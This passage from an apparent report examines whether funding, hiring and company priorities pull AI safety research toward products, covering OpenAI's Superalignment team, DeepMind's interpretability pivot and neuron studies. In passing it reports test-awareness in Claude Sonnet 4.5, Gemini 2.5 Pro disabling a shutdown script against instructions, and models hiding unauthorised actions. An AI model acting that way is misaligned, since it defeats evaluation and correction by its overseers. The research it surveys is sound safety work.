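A shortage of good proposals is another possible explanation. When Open Philanthropy looked for opportunities it was missing, Favaloro was somewhat surprised by how few excellent technical projects were ready for funding. Long-horizon researchers do apply when invited. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, received more than 100 applications in its first round and gave $132,000 to eight of them. But the number of applications doesn't show how many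 deserved funding, and the best theorists may not apply to funders that have told them the bar is high.

Funders who expect transformative AI soon also have a reason to avoid slow research, even if they ignore adoption. Coefficient's head of AI safety grantmaking now thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and one of Coefficient's teams plans for that case. Theory can still look attractive if AI systems can do much of the work, as Resolution hopes.

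Funders sometimes drop grants for reasons unrelated to research. In October 2026 the SFF withdrew its recommendation to fund John Wentworth, who had argued that funders reward easy problems. The SFF cited his public statements, not his research. Someone counting grants to theorists would see one fewer and could easily mistake that for a judgment about the research.

Comparing accepted and rejected proposals would be much more informative than listing grants. Critics would have direct evidence if a funder turned down some theoretical proposals because no company would use the results, even though its reviewers rated them as highly as the benchmarks it funded. Funders rarely publish what they reject. The Long-Term Future Fund did publish anonymised accounts of proposals it had narrowly turned down, so confidentiality is not the only obstacle.

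## What does hiring show?

Hiring could pull safety research toward products even if every grantmaker ignored adoption, because AI companies employ many safety researchers. A job offer is a loose kind of adoption, and job openings also influence people who are never hired. A student can read the listings, guess what employers want, and drop a theoretical project years before any funder has judged it.

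*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the hiring evidence from spring 2026, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical safety fellowships this year, although many of the programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, reports that 80 per cent of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. There is little information about what graduates of most other programmes do next.

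### Company vacancies

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, covers the roles that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were advertising in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17 to 31 per cent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. Much of the growth was in technical staff who help business customers use AI. Research made up 12 per cent of openings at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3 per cent of its list, which implies roughly 700 openings in total, with about 50 in research and nearly 200 in sales and related jobs.

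These figures are limited evidence about safety research, because Denain and Hutcheson don't separate it from other research and give no research share for the year before. Research's share of openings could also have fallen without any cut in the number of research openings. If the mix of Anthropic's other openings stayed the same while sales openings grew, research would have fallen from about 14.5 per cent of the list to 12 simply because the list got longer. The same calculation for OpenAI gives a fall from 8 per cent to 7.

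Vacancies are also a poor guide to who already works at a company. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one advertisement for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, looked at staff instead and suggested that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. That is a newspaper columnist's rough estimate, and it doesn't distinguish work on current products from work on future systems.

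The 80,000 Hours job board gives a closer view of safety jobs, because the charity lists only roles it thinks could do a lot of good. Between March 2023 and March 2026, it listed 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, each tagged with one or more skills. Research was the most common tag, at 43 per cent of postings. The table shows the postings from employers that are easy to classify. Its company row covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek.

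| Employer | Postings | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public bodies | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |

Companies advertised more research roles (239) than nonprofits (205), universities (196) or public bodies (186), but they posted so many jobs overall that research made up the lowest share of their listings. The skill they asked for most often was security, which has an obvious commercial use. Protecting models from theft keeps dangerous systems out of the wrong hands, and it also protects a company's most valuable property. The low research share and the demand for security both fit what critics of adoption metrics expect. However,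 the share is low partly because companies need many security engineers, whom university departments have less reason to hire.

The board also misses many jobs, especially senior ones, because employers fill them privately, and it lists some jobs more than once. The tags record only the main skills for each job. The "research" tag can include legal or policy research, and no tag distinguishes an engineer who will filter chatbot answers from one who will study how to supervise superhuman systems.

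Some recent vacancies suggest that companies don't hire only people who improve their products. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) describes Anthropic recruiting specialists in severe harms, at salaries in the middle to upper $200,000s. A spokesperson said the company regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to stress-test its systems before a model goes live. These specialists add no feature that a customer would pay for, but their work protects the company's reputation. It also concerns the next model to be released, so it isn't long-horizon research.

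### Experimenters and originators

Employers have described the researchers they want in more detail in interviews than in job advertisements. In early 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024). The paper sorts researchers into three types. Iterators are strong experimenters who run many tests quickly and adjust to the results. Connectors link experiments to theory and start new research directions. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most as managers and communicators.

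Safety teams at AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators, because they had a large backlog of experiments to run. Small nonprofits also wanted Iterators; most had grown up around one Connector's ideas and had little use for another Connector. One interviewee complained that there were already a lot of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals that built on a few established directions to proposals for many speculative new ones. In the interviews, universities valued Connectors more than companies or small nonprofits did.

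This was a discouraging market for someone hoping to start a new line of theory, but none of the reasons employers gave was about products. A backlog of experiments creates demand for experimenters whether the experiments concern next month's chatbot or a system ten years away. The categories describe how people work, not what they work on. Most of the Connectors whom yams and colleagues had in mind could also design and run experiments. One example they gave was Buck Shlegeris, whose research aims at problems that companies will recognise only later.

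The interviews are limited evidence. All were anonymous, and yams and colleagues blended them into a consensus view without reporting how many people held each opinion. The interviewees also predicted different future needs.

MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, but a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, because AI would take over more of the work of running experiments. In a comment on the report, a member of the MATS team added that companies still wanted Iterators but admitted that AI would largely replace Iterators' skills within a few years. They were starting to look for people who combined both types, or for Iterators with exceptional judgment about which questions to pursue.

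If those employers are right, anyone who trained for the jobs advertised in 2024 was learning the skills that would lose value soonest. A funder guided by hiring demand would have made the same mistake. The change would also help people with original ideas, even if funders kept using adoption metrics. It would not necessarily help long-horizon research, since a company can ask its Connectors for new ideas about its current products. The forecast is only what managers expected at the time. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, the MATS team member said they had not formally checked but thought its predictions were right about the general direction.

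The 2025 interviews also showed that organisations lacked senior researchers who could supervise beginners, a shortage that has little to do with views on adoption. They therefore hired people who needed almost no supervision, and the evidence they trusted most was a recommendation from someone they knew who had worked directly with the candidate. This makes it hard for beginners with ambitious ideas to get hired. Yams and colleagues noted that training a Connector is slow and produces few results along the way, whereas a new Iterator can do useful work fairly quickly. A team with too few supervisors would therefore favour Iterators even if its leaders thought Connectors did more good in the long run. Grantmakers face a similar problem when theoretical proposals take longer to assess.

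Hiring is also weaker evidence of adoption because, as MATS found, the largest companies treat safety research and implementation as separate jobs. Researchers try out new ideas, while implementers build them into production models without making the models worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Companies usually fill implementation jobs with their own engineers. A university researcher who joins a company may therefore never see their method used in a product, and if it is used, the person who implements it may never have attended a safety fellowship.

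In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) reports a survey he ran with Benjamin Todd for 80,000 Hours. The respondents ran organisations working on the safe development of powerful AI. They found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understood AI. That list includes no research topics, and the published results don't separate companies from nonprofits or give the number of respondents behind each answer, so they can't show whether employers prefer product-aligned research.

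The respondents strongly recommended that applicants publish work, build things with AI and show them off, because employers need evidence that a candidate can do the job. This could push applicants toward short projects, since someone who spends two years on a hard theoretical problem may have little to show by the end, while someone who builds a monitoring tool has a demonstration after a month. A short project need not improve a product, though.

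### What became of OpenAI's long-horizon teams

Companies have occasionally set up whole teams for long-horizon research, and what happened to those teams is more direct evidence than any job advertisement. OpenAI announced the best-known one in July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*. The team was to work out how to make AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. OpenAI expected RLHF to fail for such systems because people could not reliably supervise them. It planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability and then use vast computing power to have it work on the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years", and said it would work in addition to the staff who made ChatGPT safer.

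OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that about 25 people remained when the company reassigned them in May 2024. Half a dozen people familiar with the team said that it never received close to 20 per cent, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. The shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. Tech Brew summarises a later *New Yorker* investigation that put the team's share at 1 or 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

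One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or a small amount at first and most of it at the end. A share of 1 or 2 per cent in the first year would break the promise under the first two interpretations but not the last. The question became moot when OpenAI closed the team.

Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which is almost exactly the critics' claim. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, replied that the company needed "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and close harmony between safety and capabilities. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models in development and less theory about future ones. Defenders of adoption metrics make a similar argument, so the two sides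 may have partly agreed about what was happening but disagreed about whether it was wise.

Internal politics is a rival explanation. Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never came back to work after Altman returned. Kahn's sources thought the team had lost the only person with enough influence to win it computing power, and most said its problems got worse at that point. One disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the start. If that person is right, politics can't be the whole explanation.

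The Superalignment team's research continued after the team ended. Leike moved to Anthropic, and Fortune (2024) lists several other researchers who had left OpenAI by that August, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner. Kirchner co-authored the 2026 study in which AI agents developed alignment methods, which is close to the team's original plan. Anthropic also publishes research on training models without reliable human supervision, the central problem in OpenAI's announcement. A competitor can continue long-horizon research that another company drops, at least when experiments on current models are possible.

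In 2024 OpenAI created a mission alignment team to promote its stated mission of making artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people in all areas) benefit all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. Achiam had left by August. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a larger change in July, when OpenAI's safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, who holds the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the company.

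A dispute followed over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks, all reporting to its head of safety. Neither side disputes that different senior staff now handle these risks.

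The Next Web counts Preparedness as the third safety structure that OpenAI has taken apart, after Superalignment and a team for AGI readiness. The list is weaker evidence of a pull toward products than it first appears. Preparedness tested models that OpenAI was about to release, so it was not a long-horizon team, and a company interested only in its products would still have needed the work. OpenAI may have broken it up to cut costs before a stock market listing, or because it believed risk experts work better alongside the engineers. In early August, after the reorganisation, OpenAI still slowed its next model because its hacking ability had reached a level the company classed as critical. The mission alignment team promoted a company goal, which is also different from research on future systems. Superalignment remains the clearest evidence of a pull toward products.

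The subject hasn't disappeared from OpenAI either. Dylan Scandinaro, who ran Preparedness, now works on the implications of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published in September 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, discusses how to keep increasingly capable systems aligned and how fast to let them improve themselves. The essay suggests that OpenAI's senior researchers take the question seriously, but it doesn't show how many people or chips the company has assigned to it. But earlier that year, when the *New Yorker* asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a company representative answered, "That’s not, like, a thing." The representative may not have recognised the phrase.

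### What would separate the explanations

Job advertisements mainly describe skills, and very different kinds of research use the same skills. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, invited applications for research engineers, research scientists and research managers, and encouraged machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to apply. Anyone sorting those advertisements by skill would have counted them as ordinary machine learning jobs, or as demand for what MATS calls Iterators, although the team had the most openly long-horizon purpose of any at the company.

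Records of what people worked on before and after they were hired would be much more useful. Suppose 100 people finish a fellowship, 40 of whom worked on long-horizon projects. Companies hire 10 of those 40 and 40 of the other 60. Hiring rates of 25 and 67 per cent would suggest that companies select against long-horizon researchers, if the two groups were equally good at the work. A careful study would compare graduates with similar coding scores and references, since theorists may have less practice in running experiments.

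The same records would show what recruits work on after they are hired. If only 4 of the 50 were doing long-horizon work a year later, the job would seem to have changed what they studied. If 20 were doing it, companies would be hiring experimenters and putting them on long-horizon problems, and the hiring figures alone would have been misleading. Fellowship organisers already know their graduates' projects, but they would have to ask about later work because much company research is never published.

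That comparison would miss students who changed topic before they applied to a fellowship. Organisers could ask applicants what they would study if their salary were guaranteed for five years, and compare the answer with the project they propose. A large gap would be evidence that expected jobs affect the choice of topic, though it wouldn't show whether applicants were avoiding unpopular subjects or ones they privately thought hopeless. Companies could also compare what finalists who narrowly got a job and those who narrowly missed one were studying two years later, since the two groups should start out much alike.

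Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page offers a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, which Epoch updated on 25 November 2026. A researcher could sort the safety jobs by subject, using their descriptions, and check whether the share devoted to long-horizon work was falling. It would also help to look at computing power, because a team can keep its staff and still be unable to do its work. In early 2024, OpenAI's Superalignment team, which did long-horizon research, had around 25 people, but the company routinely refused their requests for chips.

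## Does pressure to be useful discipline vague research programmes?

The best evidence that defenders of adoption metrics have is a change of direction by Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In December 2025 it gave up that goal and explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It would work instead on measurable tasks chosen for their relevance to safety, and it called on other researchers to do the same.

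### A year of better scores

A language model processes text through layers of simple units called neurons, and the activity of each layer is a list of numbers. The list is hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite the list as a longer one in which almost every entry is zero. Each entry, or feature, ideally stands for one recognisable concept. In 2023, Anthropic researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

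Training an autoencoder means balancing accuracy against readability. Let x be the layer's activity, f the list of features, and x̂ the activity that the autoencoder rebuilds from f. A common version minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|.

The first term penalises mistakes in rebuilding the activity, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. To score the result, researchers can run the model on the rebuilt activity and measure how much worse its predictions become. Suppose the model's prediction error is normally 3, rises to 8 when they delete the layer's activity, and is 3.5 when they substitute the rebuilt version. The autoencoder has then recovered 4.5 of the 5 lost points, or 90 per cent.

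Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on this method and found designs that scored better at a given level of sparsity, but didn't know what a better score meant. An autoencoder that recovers 93 per cent is more accurate than one that recovers 90, but the missing 7 per cent could still include whatever would reveal that the model was lying. Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, that he had not learned much in the first half of 2024.

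The team learned more when it tried to use the features for practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than one trained directly on the model's raw activity, but this was mostly false. Results were also poor on unlearning dangerous knowledge. Autoencoders did well when researchers did not know what to look for, and helped to show, for instance, that models internally represent which people and things they know facts about. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods usually worked better. The team concluded that the technique was useful, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it.

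This is good evidence for the defence, because the researchers reported findings that counted against their own earlier work and had made a prediction that could fail. It is still one team's judgment in hindsight, and nobody knows what another year of work on better autoencoders would have produced. The team also already had a measure, but a reconstruction score can keep improving without the method becoming useful. A demand for measurable progress would therefore not have helped unless it had also specified the goal.

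### The Sonnet 4.5 audit

The team's main example of useful interpretability came from Anthropic. In Anthropic's pre-release alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it thought it was being tested.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared a model's internal activity on a single pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a conversation with a real user. Subtracting one set of activity from the other gave a steering vector, a direction that roughly represents the idea of being tested. When the team removed that direction from the model's activity during alignment tests, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8 per cent. Autoencoders, which researchers had hoped would find cleaner directions, did no better than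 this simple subtraction.

The 8 per cent may not be exact. If the vector also contained a concept related to misbehaviour, subtracting the vector could have caused bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. The DeepMind researchers considered this and thought it had not happened. Kutasov and colleagues later found that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models, which also suggests that the original 0 per cent was misleading.

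The audit is weaker support for Nanda's recommendations than it first appears, because Lindsey's team didn't follow them. Lindsey found measurable tasks helpful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful during the research, when the team followed up whatever looked interesting. The DeepMind researchers thought Lindsey's team had good reasons to work so freely, but that few of their own readers would have the same reasons. The Anthropic team got its discipline from a question that somebody needed answered before a release.

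Nanda's own team succeeded with even simpler methods. While solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. The team first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, it always complied. Someone committed to full reverse-engineering might have spent months studying the model's internal workings to explain this.

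### Feedback without adoption

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind asks for feedback, which is different from asking for adoption. A researcher starts with a distant aim, such as being able to tell whether a future model is aligned. They then pick a stepping stone toward it, which the team calls a North Star, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. Next, they look for a proxy task on today's models. The team suggests checking whether success at the task would make the researcher more confident of progress toward the North Star.

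A proxy task can test a result whether or not any company uses it. In one exercise that the team praises, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to discover it. A method that succeeds has passed a demanding test of understanding. The proxy task can also be a prediction. A researcher who claims to know why a model deceives people can predict the smallest change to the prompt that will stop it, then try the change.

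Adoption can also happen without feedback. One reader asked whether Anthropic had considered using the steering vector in the opposite direction, to make Sonnet 4.5 always think it was in a test. If that didn't harm the model's other abilities, it might have reduced the tested kinds of misbehaviour to zero. This would have counted as a success on an adoption metric, but researchers would have learned very little about whether the method would still work on a model that noticed the interference.

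Nanda said in the talk that the team had not switched to applied interpretability, in which researchers take a present-day use as the goal. The team also denied that it was trying to prove its worth to Google. Its choice of problems supports these statements, though one would expect a company team to make them anyway. The team worked on hidden goals and awareness of testing, which are mainly worries about later systems, and wanted its work to pay off within about ten years, a much longer horizon than most products have. Practical use still affected its choices, and it preferred simple techniques partly because nobody would run a complicated one in production.

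The team's experience therefore supports making researchers test their ideas, but only indirectly supports funding what companies use. Company use can provide the test, as it did in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. But a funder who wants that discipline can ask for a proxy task without involving companies, much as Open Philanthropy did when it required interpretability researchers to compare their methods with simply prompting the model.

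### Ngo and Shah

Richard Ngo, whose account of OpenAI's early safety work appears above, doubted that even this milder discipline was healthy. In a reply to the announcement, he said he expected reasoning about impact, comparative advantage and ten-year payoffs to steer people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He thought it nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs would be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had invented their theories.

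The examples are less persuasive than they sound because they are chosen from people whose curiosity paid off. In practice, it matters whether good ideas give early signs of being good. Nanda's team recommends limiting open exploration, ideally to two weeks, and then either finding a task that validates the idea or moving on, perhaps after one extension.

Whether the time limit helps depends heavily on those early signs, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 5 per cent of ideas are good, that an idea takes a full year to bring to fruition, and that 20 per cent of bad ideas look promising after two weeks. A researcher who spends a full year on every idea succeeds 0.05 times a year. Another researcher drops any idea that doesn't look promising after two weeks. If 60 per cent of good ideas look promising by then, this researcher spends an average of 13 weeks per idea, tries four a year,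 and succeeds 0.12 times a year. But if only 10 per cent of the deepest ideas look promising by then, the same rule produces 0.022 successes a year. The two strategies do equally well when about 23 per cent of good ideas look promising after two weeks, only slightly more than the 20 per cent of bad ones. The time limit is therefore a good rule unless deep ideas start out looking no better than bad ones, which is roughly what Ngo believes.

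The DeepMind researchers accepted part of the objection. They agreed that some of the field should follow its curiosity, but disagreed among themselves about how much. They thought the next researcher should probably be more pragmatic, because researchers already enjoy basic science and do too much of it.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress in the world is incremental, so anyone who thinks incremental work can succeed should generally lean toward it. Ngo had complained that whole areas of AI safety no longer even aspired to solve misalignment. Shah answered that monitoring a model's written reasoning, controlling models that might be untrustworthy, and improving human oversight could each prevent a catastrophe, though people might not be able to know in advance that the problem was solved.

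Ngo then separated two complaints that the word "marginalist" had covered. The first was that some researchers had stopped trying to make models more aligned and were mainly producing evidence to influence politicians. The second was that others were still trying, but through engineering, when Ngo wanted more people to look for scientific principles. Ngo saw ambitious interpretability as science, and feared that pragmatic interpretability would be called engineering but used mainly for persuasion. A project to stop models behaving differently when tested could become part of a method for fixing them, or it could just supply better evidence to show company leaders.

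The Sonnet 4.5 audit fits this description fairly well. It showed that a problem existed but did not fix it. The evidence was still valuable, even if it came from something less than science, because a company that believes its model has a misalignment rate of zero has no reason to look for a fix.

By the end, the disagreement was mostly about whether unprincipled work helps on average. Ngo claimed that only principled work is robustly beneficial, and named agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability as nearly the only parts of AI safety that qualified. Ngo did not claim that everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. Shah accepted that any programme might backfire, including a scientific one, but expected engineering to reduce risk substantially overall. Shah also argued that if the outcome is uncertain, many things should be able to shift the odds, so it would be strange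 for ordinary engineering to have no effect.

Another commenter was uneasy about curiosity because it had driven much of the AI progress that created the danger. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, and that the field put this aside with the rise of deep learning to chase more legible metrics. Neither offered data, but if Ngo is right, AI as a whole may have already made the trade that Nanda's team recommends, with results that alarm both sides.

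### When the proxy stops tracking the goal

The DeepMind researchers noted that Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks as well as to adoption. They gave the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. Such a detector could get a perfect score on a test and still miss every strategic deception. They advised researchers to keep looking for ways a task could diverge from the goal and to replace the task when it did.

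Critics returned to this problem in 2026. One objected that it deserved much more than a warning, because the team had not explained how anyone would know that a proxy had stopped tracking the goal. The criticism is fair, but the damage depends on how the proxy diverges from the goal. Suppose each method's score is its true value plus an unrelated error from the test, and the two vary equally. If a team tries 10 methods and keeps the best scorer, its expected score is about 2.2 (in units of the typical variation in true value), and its expected true value is half that, 1.1. With 100 methods, the figures are 3.5 and 1.8. Trying more methods makes the winning score overstate the true value by more, but it also finds a better method, so a noisy test is much better than none.

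A team can also keep a second test that it never uses for choosing methods. If scores rise on the first test but not the second, the first has probably drifted from what it was meant to measure. Anthropic's held-out audits served as this second test when training on blackmail scenarios improved the test score but little else.

Neither remedy helps if the quirk is that today's models are too simple. Researchers can sometimes extract a secret by writing the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting the model continue. A commenter on the announcement expected this to work less well as models became smarter and more coherent. The trick would then score higher than methods that examine the model's internal activity on a proxy task using current models, but the ranking might reverse by the time it mattered. The commenter suggested testing the trick on models deliberately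 made aware of it. Another participant preferred real models where possible, because results from artificial ones may not generalise, but agreed that researchers could build an artificial model to test one specific expected behaviour.

A second critic in 2026 made the more fundamental complaint that pragmatic interpretability has two measures of success, understanding a model and changing its behaviour, and that the second tends to replace the first. Studying a model's internal workings takes a lot of resources, and if researchers then have to beat less demanding methods that ignore those workings, only projects that improve a metric will survive. For example, researchers can train a language model to describe another model's internal activity in words. The descriptions might help an auditor catch bad behaviour even if the describing model invents some of what it reports. That would raise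 the behavioural score without necessarily improving understanding.

This criticism is strongest for methods that are meant to explain something. It applies less to the hidden-goal exercise or to predicting the effect of a change, because a researcher cannot do well at either without learning something true. A funder could therefore reduce the risk by requiring at least one test of understanding, although such tests take more work to design.

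### The return of the neuron

Within a year of the pivot, several groups reported progress on the kind of understanding that had eluded Nanda's team. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers believed. Treating each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimated that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job and another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

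The estimate depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata called the essay a working hypothesis. Its companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer tests. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activity in another Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron, which a second model used to distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an easy test, since a description that names only the general subject could do well on it.

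Anthropic published similar results in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

A model's whole computation may be too big for a person to follow even if each neuron is easy to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9 per cent rise in prediction error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it needed about twenty times as many.

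These results count against the pivot in one respect. Cammarata spent many months studying neurons, partly in InceptionV1, an old image model very different from anything companies now sell. Nanda's team advised against exploring small or artificial models without a convincing link to safety, and a two-week limit might have ended Cammarata's project before it produced anything. Ngo could reasonably cite this as a case where curiosity led to a finding that a pragmatic programme would have missed.

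In other respects the new work is consistent with the pivot. Cammarata also criticises the habit of designing ever more sophisticated reconstruction objectives, which the DeepMind team had regretted. Tigges and colleagues checked their descriptions by predicting what neurons would do, a kind of test the team had recommended. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown in January that neurons describe a model as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Jacob Steinhardt, one of its co-authors, is among those the DeepMind researchers thanked for arguing for pragmatism before they did.

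Understanding neurons also hasn't yet beaten simpler tools at most safety tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also helped show that most of the unlearning methods tested seemed to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. Nanda's team had found something similar with autoencoders, which were good for discovering things but worse at detecting what researchers could already specify.

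testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's work and then recalled why researchers had wanted interpretability in the first place. They hoped to explain harmful behaviour in unexpected situations and to anticipate it in models that nobody had built yet. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text doesn't establish what the neuron will do in a rare and dangerous situation, which is the case that matters most for safety.

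The neuron results therefore weaken the claim that ambitious interpretability had stalled, but they don't show that the team chose badly. The team had never ruled out that the ambitious approach would work with more time and money, and had argued only that it should be one bet among several. Other people kept working on it, and the loss would have been serious only if most of the field had followed the team's advice at once.

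### Anthropic's shorter horizon

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to concentrate on a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully, but over the past year it shifted substantially toward work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey published the update on 3 December, ten days after the neuron studies, so encouraging results about neurons did not persuade the team to return to the old plan.

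Lindsey's reasons are about safety. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to catch bad intentions by reading what it writes. Anthropic has also needed to explain why its models attacked real systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking", which is a natural question for interpretability.

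A horizon of 6 to 18 months is much closer to an adoption metric than anything Nanda's team proposed. DeepMind asks whether a task on today's models is informative about future ones, while Anthropic mainly asks whether the work will soon help its own staff who train and monitor its models. The change may be wise, because silent reasoning is an urgent problem that few outsiders can study on the most capable models. It also fits the critics' prediction that company teams will drift toward their employer's current problems. Lindsey still lists basic science of how models think and generalise among the team's priorities, so the long-term work has shrunk but not disappeared.

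### Academic publishing as the alternative

A funder who distrusted companies' judgment could instead reward work that good academic journals and conferences accept. Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that this standard has also distorted research, by favouring papers on breaking AI systems over papers on protecting them.

Zhang collected the studies cited in 16 review articles on AI security and sorted them into 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Zhang could calculate a ratio for 15 of another 21 surveys, and the average was 2.15 to 1. The balance varied widely between conferences.

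| Type of conference | Fewest attack papers per defence paper | Most attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|---|
| Leading security conferences | 1.95 (ACM CCS) | 3.50 (USENIX Security) |
| Computer vision conferences | 4.64 (CVPR) | 17.00 (ECCV) |
| General AI conferences | 0.71 (AAAI) | 0.95 (ICLR) |

Zhang blames different standards of evidence for attack and defence papers. An attack succeeds if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions. Reviewers expect a defence to hold up across many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the models less useful. Each new product also gives attackers a new target, which makes it easier to publish something novel. A university group can show that a system is vulnerable, but making it robust may mean redesigning hardware or software that only a company controls.

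The overall imbalance is modest, and the count has problems. Some of the review articles covered only one kind of attack, and one of them cited 34 attack papers for every defence paper. Companies may also use defences they never publish, which would make research on defence look scarcer than it is. A young field may also need to find out how systems fail before it can protect them. The differences between conferences are better evidence for Zhang's explanation, because they suggest what gets published depends partly on the habits of each research community.

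Proxy tasks wouldn't necessarily correct this. Breaking a model is an almost ideal proxy task because it is quick, cheap and hard to fake, whereas a good defence takes much longer to test. Funders who reward clear feedback will therefore tend to favour attacks too. Adoption metrics might favour defences instead, because a company protecting a product needs defences that work outside the laboratory. Security may be a field where asking what companies use would improve on academic judgment, provided the funder also asks whether companies would have built the defence themselves.

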